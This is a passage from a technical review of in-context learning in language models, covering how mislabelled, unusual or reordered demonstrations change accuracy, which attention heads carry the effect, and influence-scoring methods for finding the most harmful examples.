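The 22.5% result may not be bad. If all 32 demonstrations call good reviews "negative", the user may well want the labels reversed, and in that case a model that reverses them is doing what the user wants. Prompts with every label flipped therefore measure how easily demonstrations override a model's prior knowledge. Measuring how well a model tolerates mistakes requires prompts in which most of the labels are right.

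### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation that fits both sides of this debate. A model can use demonstrations to recognise a task it already knows or to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels. A few film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" are enough to identify the task as sentiment analysis, even if the labels are wrong. The model can then label the next review using what it learned in training.

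To separate the two abilities, Pan and colleagues tested models on three versions of 16 classification datasets. The first had correct labels. The second had random labels, so the model could recognise the task but couldn't learn anything from how texts and labels were paired. The third removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as numbers, assigned afresh in each prompt, so the model had to learn from the demonstrations which symbol went with which kind of text.

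With random labels, performance stayed roughly the same regardless of model size or the number of demonstrations. Even models with 350 million parameters did better than guessing. When arbitrary symbols replaced the labels, small models did badly, but large ones improved with more demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, two of the largest models did as well with the symbols as with the ordinary labels.

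The random-label experiments therefore mostly tested an ability that didn't depend on the labels. A model that recognises sentiment analysis from the reviews isn't using the labels to learn how to classify them, so corrupting the labels can't do much harm. When the mapping is new, the labels are the only evidence for it, and each wrong one should do more harm. Pan and colleagues did not mix wrong labels in with correct symbols, so their experiment doesn't measure how much more.

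### One wrong rule among correct ones

Jiao and colleagues chose two tasks that models can't solve without the demonstrations. In operator induction, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. A prompt might show that 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8 and 9 ? 4 = 13, then ask for 6 ? 3. Without demonstrations, models were right 32% to 42% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing among three operators. In the other task, invented words stand for colours and objects. If "zandolex" appears in the invented names for a purple sheep, a purple scarf and a purple flower, it presumably means purple. Accuracy without demonstrations was 3% to 8%.

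The four models were Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion. Given four, six or eight correct demonstrations, they usually scored above 80%, and the larger Qwen3 model was almost perfect. Jiao and colleagues then changed the output of one demonstration to fit a different rule, for example by putting 7 ? 2 = 5 among the additions, and repeated this for each position in the prompt. The clean and corrupted prompts were otherwise identical, so the loss in accuracy comes from the wrong output and not from an unlucky choice of examples. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that such a choice can lower accuracy even when every example is correct.

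The worst loss, 58 points, was in operator induction, and the harm persisted with eight demonstrations, seven of them correct. Even the average loss of 16 points is much larger than expected from the earlier experiments on labels. One wrong demonstration in a set of four to eight is 12.5% to 25% of the evidence, so at the earlier rate of 0.31 points per percentage point, the loss would be 4 to 8 points. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it fits the idea that mistakes do more harm when a model has to learn the rule from the prompt.

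When the corruption turned a right answer in operator induction into a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. Only two operators are wrong, so a model choosing between them at random would land on the corrupted one about half the time. Both rates are well above that, so the bad demonstration moved the models toward its own rule as well as making them less accurate.

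A Bayesian learner that allows for occasional errors would barely change its answers if one demonstration in eight contradicted the rest. But these prompts included no warning that a demonstration might be wrong, and no operator fits every line of a corrupted prompt, so some of the loss may come from an unclear request as well as poor weighing of evidence. Adding such a warning would help separate the two.

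Step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem in these models. Every prompt included an instruction to reason this way, and the Qwen3 models ran in a mode that produces extended reasoning before the answer. The limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply may have cut some of that reasoning short, but a cutoff wouldn't explain why so many wrong answers matched the corrupted rule.

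### The position of the bad demonstration

Jiao and colleagues found that the damage from a bad demonstration varied with its position, even though the order of the demonstrations carries no information in these two tasks.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, found that an error in a late demonstration does more harm than one in an early demonstration. They mostly tested a coding model with 7 billion parameters on simple tasks, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the first item in a list. To see why position mattered, they divided the spread of the model's internal states within a task by the distance between tasks. A low value means that the tasks are easy to tell apart.

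Corrupting one demonstration raised this value most at the next demonstration, and the increase faded as more correct demonstrations followed. Later demonstrations therefore partly offset an early mistake before the model reaches the query, but a mistake in the last demonstration has none after it to offset it. This suggests that users should put the examples they trust least first, though tests on letters and lists are weak evidence for a general rule.

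### What happens inside the model

Jiao and colleagues used two methods to follow the conflict through a model's layers. In one, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) for each operator to predict from the model's internal state whether any demonstration used that operator. With three correct demonstrations and one corrupted one, the probes detected both the right and the wrong operator, most clearly from the early to the middle layers.

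A quarter of the probes' positive training examples had the target operator in just one of four demonstrations, as in a corrupted prompt. The probes therefore show that the model's state contains information about the odd demonstration, but not that the model treats that demonstration's rule as a serious candidate for the answer.

The other method, the logit lens, is more informative on that point. It applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. The prompt for this test asked the model to name the operator. Neither the correct operator nor the corrupted one had much probability until the late layers. In the last layer shown, the correct operator had a probability of 0.53 with a clean prompt and 0.39 with one corrupted demonstration, while the corrupted operator rose from 0 to 0.22. The correct operator was ahead by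 less than 2 to 1, although the demonstrations favoured it by 3 to 1. A Bayesian learner that assumed 5% of demonstrations were wrong would put the odds at about 360 to 1.

Jiao and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which collect information from other parts of the prompt. They identified two groups of these heads. Vulnerability heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend unusually strongly to certain positions, and their output changes a lot when the demonstration there is corrupted. Susceptible heads are concentrated in the late layers and push the output towards the correct rule when the prompt is clean. One corrupted demonstration weakens that push.

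If these heads cause the errors, disabling them should improve accuracy on corrupted prompts. It did, but mostly by a little:

| Model | Best gain from disabling vulnerability heads | Best gain from disabling susceptible heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 2.0% |

These are relative gains, so a 10% gain would raise an accuracy of 60% to 66%. They are also the best of three settings, in which Jiao and colleagues disabled five, eight or ten heads, and 18 of the 24 results were below 5%. The number of heads mattered a great deal in Llama-3.2-3B, where disabling five vulnerability heads had no effect but disabling eight gave the 11.1% gain. Disabling random heads lowered accuracy, so the vulnerability heads do contribute to the errors, but most of the harm must come from elsewhere.

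Disabling vulnerability heads also reduced the variation between positions by 12% to 23%. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared ten of the top 20 susceptible heads but only four of the top 20 vulnerability heads, so the late part of the process may be more general than the early part.

The models' uncertainty would give a user little warning of a corrupt demonstration. In Qwen3-4B, average uncertainty about the next token rose by about a fifth when a demonstration was corrupt, but the spread within each condition was about as large as that difference, so many corrupted prompts would look no more uncertain than clean ones.

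### Varying the share of bad demonstrations

Jiang and colleagues found the tolerance for up to 40% wrong demonstrations, mentioned earlier, in letter and list tasks. Beyond that share, average performance fell quickly. With the usual 15 demonstrations, 40% is six wrong ones, yet Jiao and colleagues saw large losses from just one. This may be partly because random errors support many different rival rules, as they did in the experiments on arithmetic modulo 29, whereas a wrong output in operator induction always supports one of only two rivals.

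Wrong demonstrations seem to do more harm in tasks with longer answers than in classification. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, found that errors in demonstrations significantly hurt generation, although earlier work had described classification as fairly robust. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, ran a similar test on science questions with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They adjusted the attention temperature, which sets how evenly a model spreads its attention over the prompt. With six demonstrations, the best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers, so more even attention helped when more of the prompt was unreliable. This is consistent with the behavior of the vulnerability heads, which concentrate on a few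 positions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, come closer to counting individual mistakes. They gave models ten examples of a hidden rule and asked for a Python function that implements it. The function counted as correct only if it passed all ten test cases. The tasks included operations on lists of numbers, the Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places) and the Atbash cipher (which reverses the alphabet). Unlike Jiao and colleagues, they warned the models that some examples might be wrong. The table shows the percentage of rules that the models found without writing out their reasoning.

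| Model and task | No bad examples | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Caesar | 68.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Caesar | 50.0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o, Atbash | 48.0 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o, lists | 39.9 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, lists | 43.1 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 |

One bad example halved DeepSeek-V3's success rate on the Caesar cipher, while GPT-4o did better with the bad example than without it. The effect on one model or task is therefore a poor guide to the effect on another. The warning did not prevent large drops in performance.

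A bad example may do more harm when it fits a rule the model already tends to use. In another of these tasks, the model had to work out that the sums were in base 8, where 7 + 1 is written 10, and the bad example was an ordinary decimal sum. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o found the rule 22% of the time from clean examples and 8% of the time when one of the ten examples was a decimal sum. But in base 9 its success rate rose from 3% to 8%, so the pattern isn't consistent.

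One demonstration can matter even more when it is the only one to show that another answer is possible. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) varied how many of eight demonstrations shared a label that was wrong for the final question. Qwen3-8B was never right when all eight had that label, but was right 42% of the time when seven did. This fits the finding by Min and colleagues that demonstrations show a model which answers are possible. It also shows that the effect of one example depends on the others, since the eighth matters so much only because the other seven agree.

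### Frontier models

The models in these experiments are small or old by late-2026 standards. Some newer studies test stronger models, but with different kinds of conflict.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) measures how often models give the true answer when a prompt points to a false one. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 55%, and the other frontier models scored between 14% and 45%. In the Qwen3 family, demonstrations caused most of the misleading effect. Larger Qwen3 models learned better from demonstrations but were also more easily misled by them, much like the larger models that Wei and colleagues tested.

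Frontier models also differ in how much contradictory demonstrations affect them. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tested four models with demonstrations that conflicted with their prior knowledge of images. Three coped well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 88% with no demonstrations to 12% with four, then partly recovered as more were added. All four models could learn arbitrary new labels from a prompt, so the ability to learn from demonstrations did not determine whether a model would resist misleading ones.

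Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, gave language models a linear regression problem with a description of the rule, demonstrations, or both. The prompts also stated how precise and reliable the description was. With reasoning turned on, most models came close to the accuracy of an ideal Bayesian predictor. Without it, they underused very precise descriptions. In a version where one description in ten described the wrong task, the three models tested with reasoning relied less on a description when the demonstrations contradicted it.

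So some recent models can weigh conflicting evidence sensibly, at least when they are told how far to trust it, but the unreliable part here was the description, not a demonstration. No published test seems to isolate one bad demonstration among good ones in a frontier reasoning model of 2026. Such a model might well get operator induction right almost every time, since it only has to check which operator fits most of the lines. A writing style is harder to check this way, and the small models' results don't show how a frontier model would do.

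### From average losses to a breakdown count

One bad demonstration lowered accuracy in operator induction by 58 points, so accuracy ended at 42% at most. The breakdown count is therefore 1 for any threshold between 42% and the starting accuracy. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that deliberately crafted demonstrations can also change a model's classifications.

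The average loss of 16 points is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show how many questions the model would get wrong if one particular demonstration were corrupted. Suppose that corrupting any one of four demonstrations lowers accuracy by 16 points and never corrects a wrong answer. Then 16% of all questions have a count of 1 if the same questions fail each time, and 64% do if different questions fail for each position. An adversary who could also choose between the two wrong operators might make the model fail on more questions.

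A small average drop in accuracy can hide the same problem. Li and colleagues also checked whether a model that found a rule from clean examples still found it when some examples were wrong. In one case, accuracy did not change, but the outcome stayed the same for only 70% of the rules, so 15% must have gone from solved to unsolved and another 15% from unsolved to solved. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

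The number of wrong labels needed to cause breakdown can differ between tasks. Yoo and colleagues estimated that accuracy fell by an average of 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. If breakdown means losing five points of accuracy, that implies three wrong labels among 16. On the hate speech dataset, accuracy fell by 0.815 points for each percentage point, so one wrong label is enough. Both figures come from straight lines fitted to average results, so a well-chosen wrong label could lower accuracy more.

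Someone who uses four or five demonstrations to teach a model a rule it couldn't otherwise guess should therefore assume a breakdown count of 1, unless tests of that model on that task show otherwise. If the model already knows the task, wrong labels may do little harm, but then a short instruction with no examples would probably work almost as well.

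## How much do the choice and order of correct examples matter?

A prompt can fail even if all its demonstrations are correct, because the chosen examples may be unusual or their order may bias the model towards one answer. Order affects language models, sometimes very strongly, although it doesn't affect the mean, the median or a Bayesian learner that treats examples as independent.

### Early findings

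Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled snippets from film reviews and tried them in every order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. The model tended to predict labels that were common in the prompt or came near its end. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time, although half of the test reviews were positive.

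Even when the order of the examples skewed its answers, the model could often tell good reviews from bad ones. With one such prompt, it gave "positive" too high a probability for almost every review, and raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 68% would have brought accuracy to 94%. The order had mostly added a constant to the log odds, much as a change of prior would.

Randomly chosen examples often trigger the bias towards labels that are common in the prompt. Even if two labels are equally common in the data, four random examples include two of each only 37.5% of the time.

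Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Adding examples raised accuracy but left a lot of variation between orders. Good orders did not carry over between models. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. The largest GPT-3's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

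### Separating choice from order

A new set of examples usually comes in a new order too, so it is hard to tell which change affected the result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, separated the two effects by drawing ten sets of examples for each task and putting each set in ten orders. They sorted each set by label and then alphabetically before applying the same ten shuffles to every set. They tested all 100 prompts on the same 500 questions.

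Order sensitivity here is the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten orders of one set of examples, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across the ten sets under the same shuffle, averaged over the shuffles. Across 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and the commercial GPT-5 Nano, selection sensitivity averaged 2.25 percentage points and order sensitivity 1.97. Selection sensitivity was 46% higher than order sensitivity on maths problems, but only about 9% higher on classification. For GPT-5 Nano, order mattered slightly more than selection.

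These two measures overlap, which makes the comparison less clear than it looks. Write the accuracy of set $i$ under shuffle $j$ as

$$a_{ij}=\mu+s_i+o_j+e_{ij},$$

where $s_i$ is the general quality of the set, $o_j$ is the general quality of the shuffle, and $e_{ij}$ is how well that shuffle happens to suit that set. The order measure captures the variation in $o$ and $e$, and the selection measure captures the variation in $s$ and $e$. They could therefore be similar just because both contain $e$. If no shuffle is good in general, which seems likely for maths problems sorted alphabetically, the averages imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for $s$ and 2.0 for $e$. The particular arrangement would then matter more than the set.

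Whatever the split, these averages imply a standard deviation of 2.3 to 3.0 points for a random set in a random order. Part of that is measurement noise. On a test of 500 questions, two equally good prompts will typically score about 1.4 points apart if one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions.

Some combinations of model and task were far less stable than the average. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, the standard deviation was 8.8 points when the order of the examples changed and 13.2 when the selection changed. The model's accuracy averaged 33% over 128 orders and reached 64% with the best one. For GPT-5 Nano on school maths, both standard deviations were below one point.

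### Correct but unusual examples

*Order Matters* measures what happens by chance, while *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* describes what happens when someone deliberately alters demonstrations but keeps them all correct. In a sentiment task, the researchers changed sentences like "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to begin with "I can't say", and changed the label to "negative". They added distracting facts to logic puzzles and shuffled the premises, and added irrelevant numbers to maths problems, none of which changed the answers.

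The sentiment prompts had 32 demonstrations and an explicit instruction. The table shows percent accuracy on ordinary sentences, averaged over 100 random choices of which demonstrations to alter.

| Model | No demonstrations | None altered | Half altered | Three quarters altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 |
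| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Small and older models lost the most, but only when most of the demonstrations were unusual. Altering a quarter of them, eight out of 32, lowered no model's score by more than 1.5 points, so one odd but correct example among many is a minor problem for a task this familiar.

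Altering the demonstrations reduced accuracy more on harder tasks. On easy logic puzzles, altering all eight demonstrations changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points in any model. On hard puzzles, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.6% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 75.2% to 71.5% for Qwen2.5 72B, but Qwen3.5 27B lost only half a point. Even the altered demonstrations were much better than none for Qwen2.5 14B, which scored 56.5% without any. On complex maths problems, Llama 2 7B dropped from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B versions lost nothing.

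The paper's explanation is that unusual demonstrations change the mix of evidence about what kind of input to expect and which features matter. If demonstration $i$ has weight $w_i$ in the model's prediction and the weights add up to one, the altered ones contribute a share

$$m=\sum_{i\ \text{altered}}w_i .$$

With equal weights, eight altered demonstrations out of 32 make up 25% of the evidence. If each had twice the weight of an unaltered one, they would make up 40%. Nobody has measured these weights directly, so the formula can be made to fit almost any drop in accuracy.

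Two further tests give the general idea better support. In one, the researchers replaced demonstrations with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east. With three quarters replaced, Llama 2 7B still scored 99.1%, compared with 80.3% for the altered reviews, so the content of the altered reviews did harm beyond the loss of good examples. In the other test, the researchers altered the queries, and Llama 2 7B did better with altered demonstrations (88.7%) than with ordinary ones (48.0%). Most models showed the same pattern, though two of the smallest got worse.

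In that second test, Llama 2 7B labelled 93.6% of the altered sentences correctly without any demonstrations, but only 48.0% after seeing thirty-two ordinary, correct ones. Qwen2.5 32B fell from 79.1% to 37.3% in the same way, then rose to 85.2% when a quarter of its demonstrations were altered ones. So a typical set of correct examples can make a model much less accurate on unusual queries, and someone who tests the prompt only on typical queries won't notice.

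The order of the altered examples also mattered, but the better order differed between the two models. With 28 of 32 examples altered, Llama 2 7B did better when the four unaltered ones came last (70.1% against 58.1%), while Llama 3.1 8B did better when they came first (92.8% against 85.2%).

### When there is only one example

With a single demonstration, there is no order to vary, so only the choice of example matters. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) studied this in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They tested five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on three datasets, using ten random draws of examples.

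In 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the best single example was one where the second sentence followed from the first ("entailment"). The advantage was statistically significant in six of the 11. Mistral 7B was the only model for which the example's label made no significant difference on any dataset.

The example's label affected how often models gave each answer. On a dataset with three equally common labels, Llama 3.1 8B with no example would have had to change 14% of its answers to match the true mix of labels. This fell below 1% with an "entailment" example and rose to 30% with a "neutral" one. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, a "neutral" example raised it from 26% to 61%. The figure would be 67% for a model that always gave the same label, so with one correct example the 3B model gave nearly every item the same label.

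A few more examples don't always fix this. On the same dataset, Phi-4-mini almost always gave the same label with up to five examples, but 15 examples raised its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that weights all labels equally) to 0.81, from 0.51 with none. The first example can also make vision-language models less accurate. In three small models described in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, it alone caused 86% to 100% of the total drop in accuracy.

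### Do current models still need demonstrations?

Demonstrations now add little on problems a strong model can already solve. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that worked examples had seemed to help with school maths largely because of a grading error. Common grading software took the last number in a reply as the answer, but models given no examples boxed their answer and sometimes wrote more numbers after it. Once the grader read the boxed answer, recent models such as Qwen2.5 usually did at least as well without examples. Older and very small models, such as Llama 2 7B, still gained from them.

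Qwen2.5 72B seemed to make little use of the examples at all. Replacing half of their words with "XXX" hardly affected its accuracy.

Demonstrations can also lower accuracy. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, high-quality worked solutions to problems similar to the one being tested. On a 2025 mathematics competition, one solution cut accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three cut it by up to 35%. On graduate-level science questions, the losses were 1% to 5% with one solution and 4% to 8% with three. The models tended to treat the new problem as the one they had just seen and copy its steps. In one case, both problems used the digits 1 to 8, and the model reused a way of splitting them that did not apply to the new problem.

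The solutions did contain useful information. GPT-4.1 scored 34% on the competition with no demonstrations, and 48% when it first turned a solution into general advice and then solved the problem without seeing the original solution.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), three demonstrations barely changed how accurately GPT-5 predicted which of two research ideas would work better. Its accuracy went from 57.7% to 57.9% at low reasoning effort and from 61.1% to 60.4% at high effort, differences that could easily be due to chance. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) leaves demonstrations out of its model's hardest reasoning tests, explaining that examples can limit how long a model reasons.

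Demonstrations still help when they supply something the model lacks. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark on dates and clock times, Gemma 2 9B scored 12.0% with no examples, 36.8% with two and 41.4% with eight, though some of that gain may again come from formatting. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues gave models a random walk through an unseen grid of fruit names and asked which fruit lay two steps away in a given direction. Worked examples from other grids improved all nine models tested. The models formed an equally good internal map of the grid with or without these examples, but made more use of it when they had them.

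A good description can replace many examples. In the number-guessing task used by Nguyen and colleagues, a precise and reliable description was worth about 35 demonstrations to an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the same to GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. When the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, its value fell to about 5 demonstrations, and nearly all of that came from using the demonstrations in the prompt to check it. Without that check, the description would have been worth only 0.3 demonstrations to an ideal predictor. Including a few examples may therefore help even when the instruction is clear, in case it is out of date or meant for another task.

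### Ordinary bad luck as a baseline

Suppose that one input in ten is of some unusual kind, such as a review built around a negation. The chance that four randomly chosen demonstrations include at least one is

$$1-0.9^4\approx 34\%.$$

If a tenth of inputs are unusual, a sample of eight demonstrations has a 57% chance of including at least one. Inputs can also be unusual in more than one way. With three independent kinds of oddity, each affecting a tenth of inputs, 72% of samples of four demonstrations contain at least one unusual input.

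A sample of four can't represent such a minority in proportion, either. Negated reviews make up 10% of the inputs, but their share of the sample must be zero or at least 25%. Two thirds of users would include no negated reviews, and the rest would overrepresent them.

This variation is the right baseline for judging the effect of any attack or mistake. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports that, with no attacker involved, some random sets of demonstrations did better than having none and others did worse. By the estimate in the previous section, one wrong label among 16 lowers accuracy by about 2 points on average. That is less than one standard deviation of accuracy across clean prompts in *Order Matters*, so someone who compared one corrupted prompt with a different clean one could easily miss the effect or get its sign wrong.

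Testing the same prompt before and after the change removes most of this problem, but not the model's own randomness. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits across runs with six different sets of labelled examples. OpenAI's models would have shown most of that variation with identical prompts. Repeating each prompt several times shows how much of a difference is due to the examples.

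An attack is worse than bad luck only if it lowers accuracy more than the worst of as many random clean prompts as the attacker tried. If accuracy varies roughly normally across clean prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, the worst of 100 will be about 7.5 points below the average. An attacker who tries 100 prompts and finds one that lowers accuracy by 7 points has therefore done no more damage than bad luck would. The 58-point loss from one wrong demonstration in operator induction is far larger, although the standard deviation across clean prompts may exceed 3 points for that task.

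Some clean prompts will also fail without any attack. If accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and anything below 75% counts as failure, about 5% of clean prompts have a breakdown count of 0. An experimenter who starts only from prompts that work well will leave these out, and so will overestimate how robust the model is for someone who picks four examples without testing them.

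## Can the most influential examples be identified?

The most direct way to find out which demonstration matters most is to delete each one in turn and rerun the prompt, a test that statisticians call leave-one-out. A prompt with five demonstrations needs five extra runs, plus ten more to test deleting every pair. With 40 demonstrations there are 780 pairs and 91,390 groups of four, and a pool of several hundred candidates allows far more prompts than anyone could run. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score examples with less computation.

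### Comparing prompts with and without an example

Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, build many prompts from random examples and compare those that contain a given example with those that don't. If $f(S_i)$ is the model's accuracy on a set of validation questions with prompt $S_i$, and $N_x$ of the $M$ prompts contain example $x$, the influence of $x$ is

$$\mathcal I(x)=\frac{1}{N_x}\sum_{i:\,x\in S_i} f(S_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{M-N_x}\sum_{i:\,x\notin S_i} f(S_i).$$

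This method needs only the model's answers. For each of nine tasks, Nguyen and Wong used a pool of 400 examples, along with 200 validation questions and 500 test questions. Their prompts held as many examples as would fit, up to 52, and each example appeared in at least 30 prompts on average. With 40 examples per prompt, that takes 300 prompts, or 60,000 runs of the model when each prompt is tested on all 200 validation questions.

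They then sorted the examples into fifths by influence, built new prompts from each fifth and measured accuracy on the test questions. On a set of elementary science questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 16.3 percentage points higher with examples from the top fifth than with examples from the bottom fifth, the largest gap among 36 combinations of model and task. The median gap was about 2 points, and in six combinations accuracy was higher with examples from the bottom fifth.

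Some of the low-scoring examples were visibly bad. One had the wrong answer to a question about whether "tea" has the same sense in two sentences, and another included the claim that single-cell organisms can put an animal in the emergency room. But influence did not correlate with an example's length, its similarity to the questions or how predictable its text was to the model. The best and worst examples also rarely matched across models, although they matched more often for models from the same family.

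The scores are noisy, too. The mislabelled "tea" example had an influence of −0.7 points. If accuracy varies between random prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, an average over 30 prompts is typically off by about 0.55 points. Roughly a tenth of ordinary examples, or 40 out of 400, would score that low by chance.

Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, arrived independently at nearly the same score. Theirs is the average accuracy $a$ of the prompts that contain the example. If $\bar a$ is the average over all prompts and $p$ is the share that contain the example, a little algebra gives

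$$\mathcal I(x)=\frac{a-\bar a}{1-p},$$

so the two scores rank examples identically if every example appears equally often. Chang and Jia scored 1,000 examples per task and kept the best 20. Prompts of three or four examples from these 20 were 7.7 points more accurate on average than prompts from the whole pool, across five tasks and two models.

An example with a high score tends to raise accuracy, but its label may be wrong. In one test, Chang and Jia paired every text with every possible label, so that at least half of the pool was mislabeled, and selected the best examples as before. Some of the selected examples had wrong labels, but GPT-J still averaged 71.3% with prompts from this selection, compared with 65.2% for random examples with correct labels.

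### What the average leaves out

Selecting examples can raise average accuracy while barely improving the worst case. When GPT-J had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, Chang and Jia's selection raised its average accuracy from 59.8% to 70.5%, but its accuracy with the worst of 50 prompts only rose from 50.1% to 50.2%, which is no better than guessing. The worst prompt did improve on film reviews, from 50.8% to 68.2%.

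The score can also miss an example that does harm only in combination with another. Suppose two examples in a pool of 1,000 are harmless separately but ruin any prompt that contains both. If each appears in 30 random prompts of four examples, there is only about a 9% chance that they ever appear together, so the scores usually won't reveal the problem.

A datamodel is a more detailed version of the same idea. It is a simple regression that predicts how a model will behave from a list of the examples it has seen. Chang and Jia's version gives each example a separate weight for each position in the prompt:

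$$\text{predicted margin}=b+\sum_{j=1}^{K} w(z_j,\,j),$$

where $z_j$ is the example in position $j$ of $K$, and the margin is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. Selecting examples this way raised average accuracy by 6.3 points, slightly less than the simpler score did. On the subjectivity task, GPT-J's worst prompt again stayed at about 50%. A datamodel can account for position, but it still adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent two examples that are harmful only together. Researchers continue to use the approach. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) scores demonstrations for a robot by running it ten times with each of 60 random pools of five.

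The number of examples in a prompt also matters. Nguyen and Wong found that their scores helped most with eight or more examples, and that with very few, the scores sometimes did worse than other methods. Chang and Jia got good results with three or four, but only after scoring a large labelled pool, which someone who has written just five examples doesn't have.

### A regression on the model's internal states

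Running a model 60,000 times takes a lot of computation, and a formula can replace most of those runs. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted the influence function to machine learning. Their formula estimates how much the error on a test question would change if one training example counted slightly more. The formula relies on the weights a model learns from its training data. Demonstrations in a prompt don't change a language model's weights, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly.

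*DETAIL* (2024) avoids this problem by fitting a separate, much simpler model. Some small transformers make predictions as though they had fitted a regression to their demonstrations, and the method assumes that language models do something similar. It fits a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) that predicts each label from the language model's internal state just before that label, represented as a list of numbers $m_i$. The regression's weights depend on every demonstration, so the formula applies to it. One run of the language model is enough to compute all the scores.

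Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, use a closely related score with a simpler form. Write $r_i$ for the regression's error on demonstration $i$, $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty and $H=\sum_j m_jm_j^\top+\lambda I$. The influence of demonstration $i$ on a query $q$ is

$$s_{iq}=\big(m_q^{\top}H^{-1}m_i\big)\,\big(r_q\cdot r_i\big).$$

A positive value means that giving the demonstration more weight would reduce the error on the query. If the demonstration itself takes the place of the query, the result is its self-influence,

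$$T_i=h_i\,\lVert r_i\rVert^2,\qquad h_i=m_i^{\top}H^{-1}m_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the demonstration's leverage. Self-influence is high when a demonstration pulls hard on the regression and the regression still gets its label wrong. That makes the label suspect, since the other demonstrations don't support it.

*DETAIL* tested this on prompts with 20 demonstrations, four of them mislabelled. The labels were arbitrary letters, so the models (Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B) had to learn them from the prompt. Checking demonstrations in order of self-influence found the wrong labels much sooner than checking at random. Leave-one-out did hardly better than random and took about ten times as long as self-influence. The comparison is a little unfair to leave-one-out, which measured how removing a demonstration affected a single query, while self-influence tests whether a label fits the rest of the prompt.

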